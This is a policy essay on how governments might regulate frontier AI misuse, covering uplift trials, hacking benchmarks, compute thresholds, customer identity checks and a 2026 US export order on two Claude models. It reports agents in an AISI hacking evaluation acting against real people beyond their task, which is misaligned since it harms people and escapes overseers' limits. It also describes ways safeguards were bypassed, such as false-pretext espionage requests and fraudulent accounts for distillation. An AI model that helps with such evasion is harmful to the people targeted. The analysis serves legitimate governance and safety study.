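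Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, a repeat of the trial with current models could find a much bigger effect.

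### What the trials compare, and how long they take

The result of even a well-run trial depends on what its organisers count as help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked people with limited scientific training to plan mass-casualty attacks on paper, using either a search engine or an unreleased model. The researchers set their criteria in advance, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some of the model's instructions matched an expert teacher's in all four fields, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. A rule triggered by expert-level instructions would therefore have applied in all four fields, while a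 rule triggered by better plans would have applied only in the radiological field.

The choice of comparison group also matters, because a dangerous model can look harmless next to a recent model that is similarly capable. Before releasing its Beam model, the developer Reflection tested whether novices planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus got more help from Beam than from Kimi K3, an existing open model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial involved few people and no laboratory work.

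Trial results also depend on who takes part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and that insiders can get past the checks that stop others. A state laboratory may gain proportionally less from a model than a novice would, but its staff can do more with a small gain. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, partly because success in original research is difficult to define.

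Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 laboratory trial was running. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse risky biological questions, concludes that such trials are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests on the models themselves. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. That could work for hosted models, whose developers can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but the result would come too late for open-weight models.

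### When a developer cannot rule out danger

In May 2025, nine months before Hong and colleagues published, Anthropic turned on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger set of protections against misuse and theft, for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that the company's own trial on planning to acquire biological weapons helped to persuade it. Gupta and colleagues list the trial's result as a 2.53-fold gain.

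This makes the threshold the level at which a developer cannot show that its model is safe, rather than the level at which the model is dangerous. Suppose the threshold were a doubling of novices' success on a typical laboratory task. The 2025 trial's best estimate was a 1.42-fold increase, but the uncertainty interval reached 2.62, so the trial neither showed that the models had crossed the threshold nor ruled it out. These results would trigger safeguards if the developer had to rule out a doubling, but would leave the models unrestricted if safeguards required proof of one.

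A rule that applies even when test results are uncertain gives developers a reason to test well. A bigger trial might produce the same estimate with an interval from 1.1 to 1.8, and the models would then be clear of the threshold. By contrast, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous properties will give developers an incentive not to look for them.

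The drawback of applying a threshold whenever danger can't be ruled out is that the doubt may never go away. For years companies could point to biology tests on which models did worse than experts. METR notes that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests can no longer rule out danger. If no other evidence can, every new frontier model will cross the threshold, including some that add little danger. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. A usable threshold would state how much uplift and how much doubt are acceptable.

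### Hacking tests that models outgrow

Computer security is easier to test, but new models soon pass the tests. After Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulations, AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, with their safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

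That result clearly shows a large improvement. But a test that two models always pass cannot show which is better, or how much harder a target either could break into. The Decoder had reported a similar problem in the spring, when the newest models had become too capable for AISI's tests and made forecasts unreliable.

Test scores also leave room for disagreement about how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. That could mean Anthropic exaggerated the risk from Mythos, or that OpenAI took a bigger risk by offering GPT-5.5 to ordinary customers.

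Testing can itself cause harm. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people, far beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and was ready to resume most work only around 1 October, after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, during the pause.

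### DualChem and the value of secret questions

The American government has begun to develop its own tests with outside companies. On 28 October Scale AI published DualChem, built with CAISSI, the federal centre for AI testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem has 600 questions on chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses, written by experts and reviewed by people with doctoral-level knowledge. The roughly 30 models tested typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%.

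DualChem also tests how models respond to risk. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results are useful evidence about safeguards, but the accuracy figure is harder to use because the biology trials suggest that a model can answer questions well without helping a novice much in a laboratory.

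Scale keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones, which is some evidence that keeping questions private matters.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The error in counting who had chosen the right DNA was discovered because other researchers could examine the notebooks and transcripts. If the classified American hacking benchmark has a similar flaw, only people with clearance can find it. A secret threshold can also go out of date without anyone outside noticing. Agencies could avoid much of this by keeping the questions private but publishing the scores and how they wrote and graded the questions.

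### Training compute as a first filter

A compute threshold avoids most of these difficulties because it does not measure danger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments adopted such thresholds because people often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A developer can estimate compute before training begins.

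The strongest argument for compute thresholds is their low cost. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using compute only to choose which models to test, then restricting models based on the results. If developers released 1,000 models a year, running a trial like the 2025 one on each would cost $1.9 billion, while testing only the ten largest would cost $19 million. Small companies would avoid the cost, and most of their models would be harmless anyway.

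Critics answer that filtering by training computation selects the wrong models. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Models like it improve with more computation at run time, which a training threshold does not count. It is also disputable whether the total should include failed training runs or the computation used to generate training data, and two American states could decide this differently.

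In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) object that some weapons need very little compute. Ukraine's armed forces use AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on modest hardware. Gupta and Reddie prefer constantly updated tests of what systems can do, whatever their size. Their example is a good argument against using compute to measure military danger, but a weaker one against Transformer's proposal, which was meant to catch new abilities when they first appear in the largest models.

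That proposal looks weaker for abilities that have already spread, for the reasons Toner gave. Transformer suggested also counting run-time computation, or covering models that match the abilities of those above the threshold, and called the second idea "a bit of a fudge". The second idea is sensible, but someone has to test a model to know whether it matches.

### Rules for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law apply to developers based on their spending instead of their models, covering any that spend more than, for example, $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and ordinary officials can track it. If a company split its budget between subsidiaries to stay under the limit, regulators could add the subsidiaries' spending together, as they already do in banking. Like the revenue test in California's law, the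 spending test is not an actor rule in the sense used here.

Supporters of regulating developers mainly argue that danger often comes from the company as a whole. A spy might steal a training method from a badly guarded office, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. A company might have one model that works very well as an agent but lacks sensitive biological data, and a weaker model that has the data. Testing each model separately could miss the risk of using them together. Under a rule for developers, the company could be required to report regularly on any major new abilities its systems gain. That would have covered the improvement in Mythos Preview between April and May without anyone having to decide whether it was a new model.

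The proposal would not cover companies behind the frontier. A company that spends $200 million reproducing last year's most dangerous abilities would be exempt, even if it published the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no "very good answer" for a world in which such abilities are widespread, beyond heavy spending on defences. They also don't specify what the covered companies would have to do. A regulator can use budgets to decide which companies to question, but not to determine whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards, so the companies would still have to run the tests.

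### What a regulator can measure now

A regulator can measure some things well, including a developer's spending and, apart from disputes about what to count, its training compute. It can also test whether a model can break into a given simulated network, how well the model answers questions that were not in its training data, and how often its safeguards refuse requests from a known set.

How much AI helps people with laboratory work is much harder to measure, and by the time researchers have a good estimate, the models have changed. Tests also give only a rough idea of how well a model would perform against a company with alert defenders, or how much more a determined attacker could get it to do. Regulators have even less evidence about how much AI helps experts in a laboratory.

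No test can measure how many people will attempt an attack, or what a model that hasn't been trained yet will be able to do. Estimating how much uplift raises the risk of disaster is also a matter of judgement. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

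## Whether likely misusers can be identified in advance

Rules that target likely misusers work only if someone can identify those people before they do any damage. Nobody can test a person's intentions the way AISI tests a model's capabilities. Attackers are also so rare that, even with a very accurate check, most of the people flagged will be innocent.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people who mean harm. It runs a check on every account that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. The check would flag 90 people who mean harm and 99,999 honest users, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate how well such a check would work.

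Suppose the provider checks only the 20,000 users who ask for a dangerous capability, such as help writing working exploits, and 60 of them are malicious.

| | Check everyone | Check only those who ask |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Attackers among them | 100 | 60 |
| Attackers flagged | 90 | 54 |
| Honest users flagged | 99,999 | 199 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.09% | 21% |
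| Cost per attacker found, at $100 a flag | $111,000 | $470 |

The check is equally accurate whether it is applied to all users or only to those who asked for exploits. An attacker is 90 times as likely as an honest user to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 90. Among all users, those odds start at 1 to 99,999 and rise to about 1 to 1,100. Among users who asked for exploits, they start at 1 to 332 and rise to about 1 to 4.

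The narrower check leaves 40 attackers unexamined. This is harmless only if they cannot get the dangerous capability elsewhere, such as from an open model, a rival company or the account of someone who has passed the check. Checking everyone would not stop them from downloading an open model either, but it might catch some who planned to split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces.

The calculation also assumes that the check works equally well on the smaller group. Honest people who ask for exploits are mostly security testers, who look more like attackers than the average user does. If the check wrongly flagged 5% of them, only one flag in 20 would be correct. If instead attackers prepared for the check and it caught half of them rather than 90%, about one flag in eight would be correct.

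### Who has misused models so far

Most of what is known about real attackers comes from reports that AI companies publish after closing the attackers' accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. These reports cover only people who got past whatever checks existed and were later caught. They can show how attackers evade a check, but they provide little evidence of how many people a check has deterred.

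The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each task looked harmless by itself, but the attack went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them.

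Anthropic did not say how the group had registered. It does not sell to customers in China, so the spies had presumably already got round one rule based on who they were. Asking for a passport might have slowed them down, but a government can issue a genuine passport in a false name. Checking their stated employer would have been a better test. Phoning the security firms they claimed to work for might have exposed the lie, unless the state had set up its own firm.

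The first four cases below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The fifth comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and the sixth from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

| Who | What they did | Would an identity check at sign-up have stopped them? |
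|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking activist | Got inside at least 14 organisations, from a list of 42 linked to European politics | No; the activist used paying customers' stolen keys |
| A French advertising agency | Ran about 70 fake news sites, taking whichever political side paid | No; it was a real company in a country Anthropic serves |
| Hackers in Hunan, two of them undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations | Only if they had shown their own papers |
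| Russian freelancers | Wrote software for a swarm of attack drones | Only if they had shown their own papers |
| Scammers, very likely in Cambodia | Ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men | Probably not, unless their names were already on a list |
| Operators in China | Posed as Americans angry about data centres | Only if they had shown their own papers |

The Russian freelancers and the operators in China had already disguised their location to open accounts, so they would probably have tried borrowed identity documents too. But some attackers are careless. A few of the Cambodian users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) mentions an account registered with an email address reportedly also used for phishing. A provider that checked new sign-ups against a shared list of such addresses could have caught that account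 with little effort.

Misusers are hard to identify by checking their stated purpose when most of their work is innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian freelancers, and eight of those accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. If a reviewer had asked what the team did for a living, most of the answer would have been true and harmless.

Some people don't know they are involved in misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a supposed research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives controlled. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that its local staff apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing whom they were working for. Interviewing them would therefore have revealed no bad intentions.

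Anthropic faced the same difficulty identifying likely misusers in biology. It describes five cases of working scientists whose research could support weapons development, including one who planned to adapt a dangerous bird flu to mammals, but does not claim that any of them meant harm. It points to the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

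### Fraudulent accounts by the thousand

The largest known evasion of customer rules has been for distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The accounts used for it are examples of what a sign-up check would have to detect.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest user could easily reach. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same request tens of thousands of times.

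Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At its peak, Alibaba was making nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Moonshot used 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. OpenAI investigators tied more than 15,000 accounts to a distillation campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

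Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and none of the first three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. But the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber-defence agency CISA have since described similar campaigns by six companies, including those three.

A strict identity check would have made fake accounts more expensive. To use invented prices, suppose a fake account costs $5 to set up now and would cost $100 if it needed a convincing passport and a live face to match. Replacing 5,000 closed accounts would then cost $500,000 instead of $25,000. The increase would ruin a small-time fraudster but hardly affect a company the size of Alibaba, so the check would probably work best against the least important attackers.

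### Ways round a check

People whom a provider would turn away can avoid its checks by buying access from resellers, who open accounts in bulk. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make the distillation harder to notice. Google reports that attackers get anonymous access to premium models through professional intermediaries, and that some keep their costs down by cycling through free trials.

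A shell company can hide who controls a reseller. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a company with no visible link to itself that resold access to only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the conversations for training. A provider that checked only the reseller's registration would have seen an ordinary business.

Criminals can also use an honest person's identity. Besides stealing customers' keys, one Russian-speaking gang sent victims to fake verification pages that passed their details on to a real service. The service correctly verified the victims, but the gang took over their verified sessions and kept copies of their documents.

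Finally, an attacker can use several providers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers customer checks technically simple for one cloud company but hard to coordinate between companies, because a customer refused by one can split the work among others. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the American agencies found the distillers doing this with models. They spread requests over cloud companies, resellers and the developers' own services, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked.

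Providers could share the names of customers they reject, as they already share some technical signs of abuse. That would make evasion harder, but one company's mistake could then shut an innocent person out of every major model.

### What customer checks have done in banking

Anti-money-laundering laws have required banks to check their customers for decades, and Egan and Heim based their scheme for cloud providers on this practice. The banks' record is discouraging, but most of it covers identity checks and payment monitoring together, so nobody can say how effective either is alone.

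The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, the police or another agency followed up on 4% of reports. If that share held for all the reports, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry, and the banks spent about $94,000 on compliance for each report followed up, out of a total of about $2.4 billion that year. These figures probably make the system look worse than it is, because the banks want lighter rules and a report that nobody follows up at the time can still help a later investigation.

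In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seize less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. That figure leaves out people deterred by anti-money-laundering checks, who are very hard to count.

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients. They asked for a shell company whose owner would be hard to trace. International standards require such firms to identify the owner, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. A bank or AI provider that checks a company's papers relies partly on these firms to have identified its owner.

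The checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. In the World Bank's 2017 survey of people without bank accounts, about one in five gave a lack of documents as a reason. The same year, a study for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with their banks, such as delayed transfers or closed accounts. A bank earns little from a small charity working in Somalia and risks a large fine if something goes wrong, so refusing the charity can be cheaper than investigating it. An AI company that faced fines for serving the wrong customer would have the same reason to turn away a three-person security firm.

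The provider of a hosted AI model can see what users ask it to do, whereas a bank sees only that money moved from one account to another and has to guess why. Banks' screening is harder to avoid, however, because nearly all banks have to apply similar rules, while someone OpenAI rejects can download GLM-5.3 instead.

### Nationality and ownership as predictors

A provider could also try to identify likely misusers by where customers come from or who owns them. Many of the most serious cases in the companies' reports involve China or Russia, including the espionage campaign and every distillation campaign that Anthropic attributed to a named developer.

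The reports are a poor sample for testing whether likely misusers can be identified in advance. Anthropic does not allow use from China or Russia, so people there break its rules just by logging in. In all five biology cases, the scientists had evaded regional restrictions, and Anthropic closed several of their accounts for that reason. Investigators also look harder at places they already suspect. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

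Even if misuse rates really differed between countries, a user's country would be weak evidence that the user was malicious. If one country supplied a million of the 10 million accounts and half of the 100 attackers, its users would be nine times as likely as other users to be malicious, but 99.995% of them would be harmless. Banning them would remove 50 attackers and 999,950 honest people, and would miss the other 50 attackers, including anyone like the French advertising agency.

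Nationality is also weak evidence when combined with other signs. In this example, coming from the suspect country multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by about five, compared with 90 for the check described earlier. Attackers can often appear to come from another country by using a service that disguises their location.

Ownership is a better predictor for some purposes, because a government can put pressure on a company whatever its managers intend. Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns supports this, because the developer behind the accounts mattered more than the individuals who typed the requests. An ownership rule still requires someone to trace the owner, who can hide behind a shell company, as MiniMax did.

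Nationality is harder to justify as a test for individuals. A Chinese-born cancer researcher in Boston cannot change where she was born, and every company that used the test would wrongly treat her as a likely misuser. In 2022, the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, partly because it had created the impression that officials held people with ties to China to a different standard.

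Supporters of nationality rules answer that a foreign government can threaten a researcher's relatives, and that the theft of one frontier model could do more damage than refusing thousands of accounts. These risks could justify extra checks on the few people who handle a developer's model weights. The argument is much less convincing for ordinary customers, who only receive answers and whose accounts a provider can close.

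### Privacy, and a smaller group to check

Honest users lose some privacy when their identities are checked. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that some people treat an AI model as a therapist or close friend, and that a leak of those conversations could do a lot of harm if they were linked to a verified name. The identity documents are also a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

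Checking only the people who ask for a dangerous capability answers much of this objection. In the earlier example, 20,000 users would have to prove their identity, and the other 99.8% could keep using the model without doing so. BlueDot Impact similarly argues that someone who wants a therapist is unlikely to need a very dangerous capability. The burden then falls on security testers and biologists, who can at least expect something in return, as members of the trusted-access programmes do. People in those fields without an employer or the right documents would still lose out and would need some way to appeal.

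### Watching what users do

The alternative to screening people before they get access is to watch how they use the model. Most of the cases above were discovered this way or through a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), about another network in Cambodia, credits a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp.

Some evidence suggests that a user's conduct is a better guide to risk than their background. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how far the model could help, and the actual or likely damage. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. Whether someone used the chat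 window or a programming tool made no clear difference.

The best single sign of high risk was a request for help moving between machines inside a network the user had already broken into. The 54 users who made this request scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The score reflects what users did, which explains part of the difference. The study included no honest users, so a provider cannot use it to estimate how often security testers make the same request.

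A provider can combine the earlier check with a test of behaviour. Suppose it watches the 253 people it flagged, and this second test catches 80% of the attackers among them and wrongly implicates 4% of the honest users. That leaves about 43 attackers and 8 honest people, so more than four in five of the remaining flags are right. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If both flag anyone who writes exploits, the second will mostly repeat the errors of the first.

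The main weakness of monitoring is that it can be too slow. Anthropic describes a criminal who went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who checked the criminal's account the next morning would be too late to protect that company, but might still prevent an attack on another.

Some misuse also looks ordinary at every step. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find intermediaries to get around European trade controls, but each request was for something like a price quote or a tender document. Other users hide their conversations from the provider. A platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic does not operate routed its requests through a service that kept no records, and it sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model.

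Safeguards inside the model do not depend on recognising the user. The bird-flu researcher could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked the work. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking ability, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

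Filters were much less useful in three of the five biology cases. In two of those three, the scientists were working on toxins, apparently for medicine, and their work was largely unhindered because Anthropic had built its filters to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concluded that in such fields a filter alone cannot allow good uses while blocking bad ones, and that providers need to know something about the account and the institution behind it.

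Anthropic now combines the two approaches. When its systems detect signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, they can require the user to prove their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. Because the check follows suspicious behaviour, most customers never face it, and a smaller share of those who do are innocent. The check may also make bans harder to evade. After Anthropic closed the virology platform's accounts in May 2026, the operator returned within days and was using ordinary subscriptions under new names within weeks.

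## The June 2026 order against foreign access to two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use an AI model because it was worried about what the model could do. The rule covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with its strongest filters yet against hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners.

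### Eighteen days

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to its 12 June statement, the company, US officials, the UK's AISI and private testers had by then spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

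Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

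The order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the approved list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic put it back on sale the next day. Glasswing partners outside the approved list, including the foreign ones, waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic worked with the government on their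 access, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

### Who needed a licence

Lutnick's letter covered both ordinary exports, which leave the country, and "deemed exports", which happen inside it. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in the same office, the law treats that as an export to France, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident. Whether someone needed a licence therefore had little to do with whether they were likely to attack anyone.

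| Who wanted to use Fable 5 | Did Anthropic need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A bank's security tester in Toronto | Yes |
| A French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's own office | Yes, as a deemed export |
| An American citizen living in London | Probably, because of the destination |
| A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Boston | No |
| A ransomware operator in Ohio with an American passport | No |

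The order addressed the risk that worried officials only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality that evening, a ransomware operator in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5 with the same flaw in its safeguards, and a foreign spy could have tried using a stolen American account.

Lutnick may have intended to stop everyone, Americans included, from using the model. In a post reproduced on Backlist, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out." Lutnick replied, "That's the point." In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, also says he thinks this was the real goal. If so, officials wanted the effect of a capability rule but used a nationality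 rule because export law was what they had available. The executive order signed ten days earlier gave them no power to require a licence.

The order showed that a rule about users cannot work on the day it takes effect if the company lacks the information the rule depends on. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies since 2025, but tracing a company's owners did not tell it the citizenship of each user. Because Anthropic never applied a nationality rule, these 18 days provide no evidence of how well such a rule keeps attackers out.

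### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. The government can send one without a public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Before this order, the department had never used one to cover every foreigner.

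The department cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets it place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This is close to a capability test, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is an end-user control, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second choice odd, since the rule names certain countries and the order covered every country.

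Even if the department could control these models, it was unclear what Anthropic had been exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities, among them the models' weights and their answers. The weights fit best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. The answers might count as exports if they contained information needed to build a hacking tool. But a rule about dangerous answers would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted, and whether they could was the point in dispute.

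That leaves access itself, but the department had long advised that using software remotely is not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues by analogy that letting a foreigner in the United States put questions to a model should not be a deemed export, because giving that person a finished program is not one, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from the program to its source code.

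According to the essay, the department will probably answer that foreign developers can copy a model through distillation. Anthropic has reported campaigns that support that answer. But distillation requires a huge number of questions, which is a reason to limit bulk use rather than to stop a tester in Toronto from asking a single question.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, thinks that the law was built for things that move, whereas with a hosted model only access to the model's abilities crosses the border. To begin filling this gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill, which would extend export controls to remote use, was still pending at the end of June. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown read it as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked the power to control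 remote use. When the department restricted chip rental by Chinese companies in November, it attached the licence to the shipment of the chips.

The courts never settled whether the order went beyond the department's powers. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it did. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The firm says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Without a ruling, a future administration could send the same kind of letter, and another customer could bring the same suit.

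Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route, in which officials would first identify the technical features of a model that worry them, then publish a control in a holding category that export law keeps for new technology. This would be an ordinary capability rule, with a threshold that every developer could read.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the Amazon researchers' technique was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

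Anthropic said that the technique uncovered only minor flaws and unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how a flaw could be exploited, but every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too. The company also disputes that officials gave it a real chance to cooperate. CEPA (2026), a policy centre strongly critical of the order, relays Anthropic's complaint that it received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details.

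Anthropic ran those tests on its own behalf, but the government has published nothing to contradict them. If the tests are right, the technique gave attackers no help that they couldn't already get from models that nobody had restricted. In that case, Toner's objection to controlling abilities that have already spread applies.

The government's case is stronger if the technique mattered as a warning that a worse one might follow, rather than as a danger in itself. Someone had got past the filters within days of release, and only those filters kept the public from the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a way past all of Fable 5's safeguards at once. This is a reasonable argument for pausing the model while engineers checked, but not for pausing it only for foreigners.

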